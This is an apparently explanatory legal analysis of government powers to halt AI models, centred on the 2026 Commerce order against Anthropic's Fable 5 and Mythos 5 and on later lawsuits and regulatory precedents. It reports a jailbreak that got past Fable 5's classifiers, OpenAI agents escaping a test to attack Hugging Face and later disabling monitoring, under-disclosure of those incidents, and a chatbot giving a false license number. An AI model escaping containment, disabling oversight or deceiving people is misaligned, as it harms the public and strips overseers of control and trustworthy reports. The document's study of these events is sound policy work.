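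The decision could still weaken an agency's halt order indirectly, because companies obey such orders partly to avoid daily fines. Those fines are meant to deter, so a developer could argue that only a jury may decide whether it owes them. The government could reasonably respond by citing *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let the government impose workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case and did not overrule it. A duty to switch off an AI model when an agency orders it seems closer to a workplace safety rule than to fraud, but the current Court might not agree. Congress could avoid the question by having the agency sue for the fines in federal court, where the developer could ask for a jury. The halt would stay in force during the lawsuit.

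The appeals court in *Jarkesy* had also held that Congress unconstitutionally handed over legislative power by letting the SEC decide, without any principle to guide the choice, whether to bring a fraud case in court or before its own judges. The Supreme Court did not address that ruling, so it still matters in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states the appeals court covers. An AI law that offered both routes would be safer from legal challenge there if it specified when the agency should use each one, as the Clean Air Act does by allowing an EPA order only where a lawsuit would be too slow.

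## What happened when the US government ordered two AI models cut off in June 2026?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department halted two AI models with its own order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Congress had not created an emergency power for AI, so the department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

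Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both are built on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations to help defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

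### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

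Some officials were worried before Amazon called. Anthropic had released an earlier version of Mythos to selected organizations in April, and the government had approved a list of 111 more. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 others. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

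The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got on Friday, June 12. Officials said they spent hours that morning trying to persuade it to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials were unmoved because they felt they had "proof".

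The 90 minutes ended at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a license before providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere, "until further notice". Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

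By about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone. Formally, Lutnick had imposed a licensing requirement that left Americans free to use them. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal.

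The letter gave Anthropic less protection than a mine inspector's order, which comes with a detailed description of the danger and a prompt independent hearing. According to Anthropic, Lutnick gave no specific details of the danger. The later negotiations were with the same government that had issued the order. Anthropic obeyed but said publicly that the decision was wrong.

### How the models came back

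Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. The first talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, with the controls still in place. According to the US official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. But the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, found the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to do more.

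On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

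The same letter restored Anthropic's foreign employees' access to Mythos 5. Rozenshtein had warned that export controls might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An agency that halts an AI model should probably exempt the people repairing it, as the Mine Act does for miners making repairs.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work, which made the model slightly less useful.

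Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government research. It is hard to tell which of these promises Commerce had demanded. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" in the June 26 letter but did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed. By contrast, EPA's order closing the Limetree refinery listed the company's obligations.

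### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls.

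Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. In its first statement, it said that a demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

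The company ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Other cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

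None of this fully answers the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a weaker model could find the same flaws, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to restrict a much stronger model and somebody had got past them within days.

Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak might get some of these through without reaching anything dangerous. In its reply, Anthropic said Amazon's jailbreak was of this kind. It contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities and which nobody had found for Fable 5.

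The important question was therefore whether Amazon's technique, or a variation of it, could get Fable 5 to do things that weaker models could not. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such ability. The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but Axios does not say when, and the results are not public. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is consistent with CAISI's rejection of the first repairs, because generally strong safeguards can still fail against one technique.

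The government may also have had a reason that it did not give Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If so, the case for acting that night was much stronger. But it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

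Critics suspected another motive, since the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a separate dispute. Sacks denied any connection.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a named item. Commerce can send these letters without first publishing a proposed rule for comment, and had regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, those earlier letters usually concerned particular buyers, whereas this one covered foreign nationals everywhere.

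Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the Export Administration Regulations that implement the act, lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

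The law firm thought Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A provision about Russian and Chinese military intelligence is an odd reason to cut off users in countries like Canada.

Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. When an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. An engineer who hands over blueprints has clearly released technology, but a Fable 5 user only types a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

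The order went against the Commerce Department's past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau advised that using software remotely on somebody else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown interprets the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power.

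Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one possible reply from Commerce, based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to releasing the technology. But under the regulations, giving a foreign national a program's object code (the version a computer runs) is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that distillation should not count as a release either, because it is a similarly laborious way to extract something the company never handed over.

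Rozenshtein suggested treating the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of the equipment and software for cyberattacks may be on the control list, so an answer that helped a foreign user build such a tool could need a license. This reading fits the government's concern better, but most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which Anthropic disputed.

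The department had a stronger case when it came to employees who could access the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Its case looks weak for ordinary users. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### A customer goes to court

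Anthropic did not sue over the order. It was negotiating to get its models back and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with both. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order would also discourage other developers from opposing the administration: "Companies will not screw with the White House."

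A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It used Fable 5 to build and run its platform, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On June 23, it filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington, D.C., asking the court to set the order aside and to block it during the case with a preliminary injunction. In the complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

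Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model on a company's own servers, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The last of these, the main law behind American economic sanctions, does not allow the government to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exemption protected Fable 5 and its answers.

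The APA claim faced a serious obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the APA's judicial review provisions. Legion might have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing it had acted arbitrarily or ignored evidence.

Legion's broadest argument relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that EPA could not use a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift away from coal. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the doctrine was central to the Court's February 2026 decision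 against the administration's emergency tariffs.

Legion had reasonable grounds for using it. The order cut off a product that had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count, the department had never used its powers in this way, and Congress was still considering whether to let the department regulate remote access. On June 2, President Trump had also signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and, as Rasser points out, expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

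The government could have answered that Lutnick had restricted only two products from one company, and that he did so for national security, an area where judges usually give officials more freedom. It could also have argued that Congress wrote the export law broadly because nobody can predict which new technologies will be dangerous. A court might have avoided the doctrine by ruling that using a hosted model is not an export.

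No court ruled on these issues. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Samuel Sloan had overcome a similar problem in his case against the SEC, because the agency was likely to repeat its order. Legion could have tried the same argument, and it would have helped that Lutnick had reserved the right to change the terms. But a small company that has its service back has little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

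### What a judge would have needed to see that evening

If the government had asked a federal judge for a temporary restraining order on the afternoon of June 12, it would have had little excuse for asking ex parte (without Anthropic taking part), because officials were already on the phone with the company. The judge could have had both sides on a call within an hour or two.

To get an injunction, the government would first have struggled to find a law that Anthropic was breaking. Before 5:21 p.m., no rule clearly required a license to let foreigners use Fable 5, so there was no obvious export violation for a judge to stop. Lutnick's letter created that duty, and the government could have gone to court if Anthropic had refused to comply. But it would then have had to show that it was likely to win the argument over whether using a model is an export.

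Other laws would have been little help:

- California's SB 53 is for the state's attorney general to enforce, and it does not provide for an order to withdraw a dangerous model. A few minor software flaws were also a long way from its definition of a catastrophic risk.
- The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop a company from deceiving customers. But Anthropic says it had stated at launch that some jailbreaks would get past Fable 5's safeguards, so a judge could hardly find that it had promised perfect protection.
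- Federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers. Nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of doing that or of meaning to help someone else do it.
- A state could have tried a claim of public nuisance, an old common law claim against conduct that endangers the public. Courts disagree about whether it covers the sale of a lawful product, and a judge would probably not settle that question in an evening.

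None of these would have given the government a good chance of getting a temporary restraining order to take Fable 5 offline that night. A law like section 303 of the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA go to court on the basis of the danger alone, would have, but no such law existed for AI.

Even with a suitable law, the government would have needed better evidence than it gave Anthropic. The company said in its statement that day that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. A judge would have wanted a sworn statement from one of Amazon's researchers, with the requests they typed and the answers they received. Anthropic had already seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had checked that other models could do the same things. At a hearing, the judge could have asked the government to respond to that point before ruling.

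Six days later, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of the same information. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026), they asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who would decide when to lift the controls, and on what criteria.

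The judge would also have had to consider whether a narrower order would work. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that was little evidence about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was available only to selected organizations. The government might have cited its worries about who was on Anthropic's list, but those would have justified only removing particular organizations. For Fable 5, the judge could have considered a short pause while Anthropic repaired the classifier, and would have had to weigh this against the harm to users. A British member of Parliament told reporters that UK hospitals had been using the model, according to Nolan. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangers, also lost access while it was evaluating the models.

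On the public evidence, a judge would probably have refused to order both models shut down. Proof that a Chinese group was already using the jailbreak could have changed that, at least for Fable 5, because it would have shown that the harm was far more immediate. Officials could have shown a judge classified evidence in private, but they would have had to put it in a sworn statement, and the judge could have asked how they knew.

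## How have courts and other regulators acted against AI systems?

No judge ruled on the June order. In other cases, officials have sued an AI company, ordered chatbot companies to stop handling personal data, and taken driverless cars off the road by suspending permits.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, four months after hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California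 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The suit avoids the dispute over whether nuisance law covers selling a lawful product, because it is about how OpenAI ran its own tests and what its agents did to outsiders. That is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory whose fumes drift over a town.

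The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each misled customer as a violation.

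Neither Xinhua nor NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports any request for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. Unless the state asks for one, OpenAI can keep testing models while the case proceeds. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. An ordinary nuisance case can be very slow. California communities sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, and the case settled in 2019.

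The state could still ask for early relief. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld a preliminary injunction against gang members on a nuisance theory. California courts use a more flexible test than the one in *Winter*. They weigh the chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This resembles the approach Justice Ginsburg favored in her *Winter* dissent.

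Bonta's delay would be a problem, because he sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. A shorter delay hurt xAI in Minnesota, where the judge wrote that it "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Bonta has a better reason for waiting, since he needed information that only OpenAI had. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and says it received little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. He could also point to newer incidents. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

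OpenAI would answer that it has already fixed much of the problem. It says it has isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. A spokesperson also told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A judge might see less need for an urgent order against a company that is already making changes, though a promise not to repeat the conduct does not normally end a case.

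The judge would also have to decide what to forbid. An order to "test models safely" would be too vague to enforce. An order not to run agents with hacking abilities on any machine that can reach the internet would be clearer. But to draft one, the state would need to know how OpenAI's test systems work, and it says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had gone further, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the same court under the Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the aim as halting further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that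 AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also lists smaller incidents that have already happened, including an AI agent's false report to Philadelphia police.

Unlike Bonta, these plaintiffs are private parties, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization may meet this requirement by spending its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the groups can argue that they qualify. But a judge cannot tell from a forecast of catastrophe, even a chief executive's, which test or training run to stop.

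### A fast order against one user

No state appears to have won a TRO or preliminary injunction against an AI service in 2025 or 2026. The closest example came from a private lawsuit.

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. She said ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system had deactivated his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", but an employee restored it the next day.

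Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to make OpenAI cut off the man's access to all its products and ensure he had not opened new accounts. Judge Harold Kahn held a hearing on April 13, four days after Doe sued. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

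OpenAI had suspended the account the day before Doe sued, so the order mainly stopped the company from reversing its own decision, as the order at the Limetree refinery had. The request was also easy to grant because it concerned one account, a specified kind of harm and a man already charged with serious crimes. A judge would find it harder to decide whether to switch off a model used by millions of people.

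Even this narrow order affected a user who could not contest it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) pointed out that he was not a party to the case and so could not assert his free speech rights, and asked whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way. OpenAI had little reason to argue for a customer it had already suspended. A company ordered to halt a whole model would fight the order to protect its revenue, which may also protect its users' interests. But if a government targets individual accounts, probably nobody will represent the account holders unless the judge arranges it.

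Pennsylvania has asked for a broader order. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people create AI characters, over a character called Emilie that claimed to be a psychiatrist. According to the law firm Dechert, the state says that Emilie had more than 45,000 interactions with users by mid-April and gave a false license number when asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. The state wants a preliminary injunction to stop the company's chatbots from acting as medical professionals. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the state asked the court to stop the conduct immediately.

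Pennsylvania has two advantages that the Government lacked on June 12. Its law already forbids the conduct, practicing medicine without a license, and its evidence is a conversation that a judge can read. Existing laws cover few dangers from frontier models so clearly. In its suit against the same company, Kentucky seeks a permanent injunction, which a court can grant only at the end of a case. The suit alleges harm to minors and also seeks penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

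### Two regulators with the same law

European regulators have moved faster, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 58 of this EU-wide law lets each country's data protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, has done so with its own urgent orders, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy | Grok's training data in Ireland |
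|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Agency order | Agency order | Application to the High Court |
| Starting point | Data leak on March 20, 2023 | Questions to the company on January 28, 2025 | X starts using posts on May 7, 2024 |
| Regulator acts | March 30 | January 30 | Early August |
| What stopped | The whole service in Italy, by April 1 | New app downloads, but not all use | Use of certain posts for training, on August 8 |
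| How it ended | Service back on April 28; a fine followed in 2024 | No settlement with the regulator announced | X made its promise permanent in September |

The Italian case began when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of some subscribers. Ten days later, the Garante's president signed an order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. An internal rule let him act alone in urgent cases, subject to later review by the full board.

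In its order, the Garante said that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, had no proper legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people. It did not find that ChatGPT was dangerous in the sense a regulator of frontier AI would mean. The Garante could establish most of its claims by reading OpenAI's published terms and trying the service, so the order was quick to prepare. An agency worried about a model's hacking abilities would take longer, because it would first need somebody to test them.

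The order only required OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy. If it did not comply, it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher.

OpenAI's executives spoke to the Garante by video within a week. On April 11, the regulator published a list of conditions, with deadlines, for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and ask users to confirm their age, and later add an age verification system. ChatGPT returned on April 28. Anthropic had no such public list during its negotiations with the Commerce Department, so outsiders could not tell what would end the halt.

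The block immediately disrupted programmers' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet restrictions also jumped. People can evade a national halt by making their computers appear to be in another country, and the developer can prevent this only by switching the model off everywhere.

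The final decision came long after the halt. In December 2024, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million for the original violations and told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. The Court of Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the order. The ruling came too late to affect the four weeks that ChatGPT was offline.

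The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On January 28, it asked the company about its use of personal data. DeepSeek's operators replied that they did not do business in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely unsatisfactory and, on January 30, issued an order with immediate effect.

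By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. But people who already had it could reportedly keep using it, and the website remained reachable. OpenAI obeyed because it wanted to keep doing business in Europe. A company that denies that the law applies to it has less reason to cooperate, so the regulator depends on app stores and internet providers to enforce its order.

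Ireland's data protection commission was better placed to act against X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the commission takes the lead on its data practices for the whole EU. On May 7, 2024, X began using European users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. It started offering an opt-out in July, after using many people's posts for more than two months. X was also about to release a new version of Grok, and the commission had failed to persuade it to wait.

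The commission then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time as a lead regulator. This section lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. X publicly called the requested order unwarranted and overbroad, but on August 8, within days of the application, it promised the court to suspend its use of European posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1. In September, X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case.

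The judge never had to rule on whether X had broken the law. The application worked mainly by forcing X to choose between a public hearing and a fairly small concession. X did not have to take Grok offline, and it released the next version that same month. A developer asked to withdraw its best model would have more reason to wait for the ruling. The Irish commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025, eight months after X stopped using the data.

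These cases do not show that one route is always faster. The Garante took ten days to act against ChatGPT and two to act against DeepSeek. The Irish commission took about three months to ask a judge to act, but it spent most of that time talking to X, and the court stage took only days. The Irish case was also easier to enforce than the DeepSeek order because X has a presence in Dublin.

Italy would now find it harder to repeat its ChatGPT order. OpenAI had no European headquarters in 2023, so any EU country's data protection authority could act against it. It has since set up a headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority normally takes the lead. But article 66 of the GDPR still lets other countries' authorities take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months.

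### Cruise and Waymo: permits for driverless cars

California has more power over driverless cars than over chatbots, because a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then started moving it to the side of the road, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with immediate effect.

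The DMV took 22 days to act partly because it did not know about the dragging at first. According to the DMV's order, Cruise met officials the day after the crash and showed them video only up to the car's first stop. The DMV heard about the rest from another government agency and got the full recording on October 13. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company had tried to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that its staff had not pointed out the dragging.

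The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because its cars were not safe for public roads and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV could stop the cars at once over the misrepresentation, and Cruise then had to regain the state's trust. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details of dozens of incidents, but he has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything.

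The DMV left Cruise's other permit in place, so the company could still test its cars with a human driver. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily stopped driverless rides nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. It never resumed driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal safety regulators. The suspension was only one cause of Cruise's failure, but it shows that an order meant to be temporary can do a company serious damage.

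California used a narrower restriction against Waymo, Google's sister company. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later, Fortune reported that month.

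A restriction like this is possible because freeways are clearly defined. The state can see whether a Waymo car is on one, and the company can program its cars to stay off. Officials who wanted to bar an AI model from "hacking" would have to define the term, which is difficult because hacking overlaps with ordinary security work. Anthropic ran into this problem when its new classifier started to block harmless programming requests.

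### What a license changes

A company that needs a license may operate only on the license's terms. The agency can require safety tests, incident reports and truthful answers in those terms, and can suspend the license when the company fails to meet them, even if the company has broken no other law.

Licensing also gives the agency a file on the product, a named contact at the company and some idea of what normal operation looks like. Otherwise, an official would have to gather all of this during the emergency.

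Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before suspending the license. But it can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it to act sooner.

The Constitution then requires a prompt hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The US Supreme Court held that they could do so without a prior hearing, because the test gave them good reason to think he was at fault. But state law did not guarantee him a quick decision afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his case. The Court found this unconstitutional. A two-week suspension of an AI model would raise the same objection if the hearing came only after the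 suspension had ended.

Aviation law has a stricter timetable. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. An AI licensing law could copy this timetable, but the five-day review would be useful only if the reviewers could understand the safety tests in that time.

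The main drawback of licensing is that it restricts every company all the time, including those that never cause an emergency. Government staff have to review each model before its release, and they may be slow or demand the wrong tests. With a general emergency power, an agency leaves companies alone until something goes wrong, but it then starts with much less information.

### What the European Commission can require

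Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Act does not require a license for these models, but all providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

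The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, using the developer's interface or source code. Under article 93, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

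It is less clear that the Commission could use article 93 within hours. The Act borrows procedural rights from an EU regulation on product safety, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. That regulation makes an exception for urgent cases, so the Commission could argue that it may request a withdrawal before hearing the company. But it must still justify the measure as necessary and appropriate, and if it relies on an evaluation, someone must carry that out first.

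The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, also does not expressly give the Commission the power to order temporary measures. The Digital Services Act gives it that power over the largest online platforms when there is a risk of serious damage to users and initial evidence of a violation. A provider that received an urgent request under the AI Act could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the request, and might argue that EU lawmakers knew how to write an emergency power and chose not to include one in this chapter.

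## Which route is faster?

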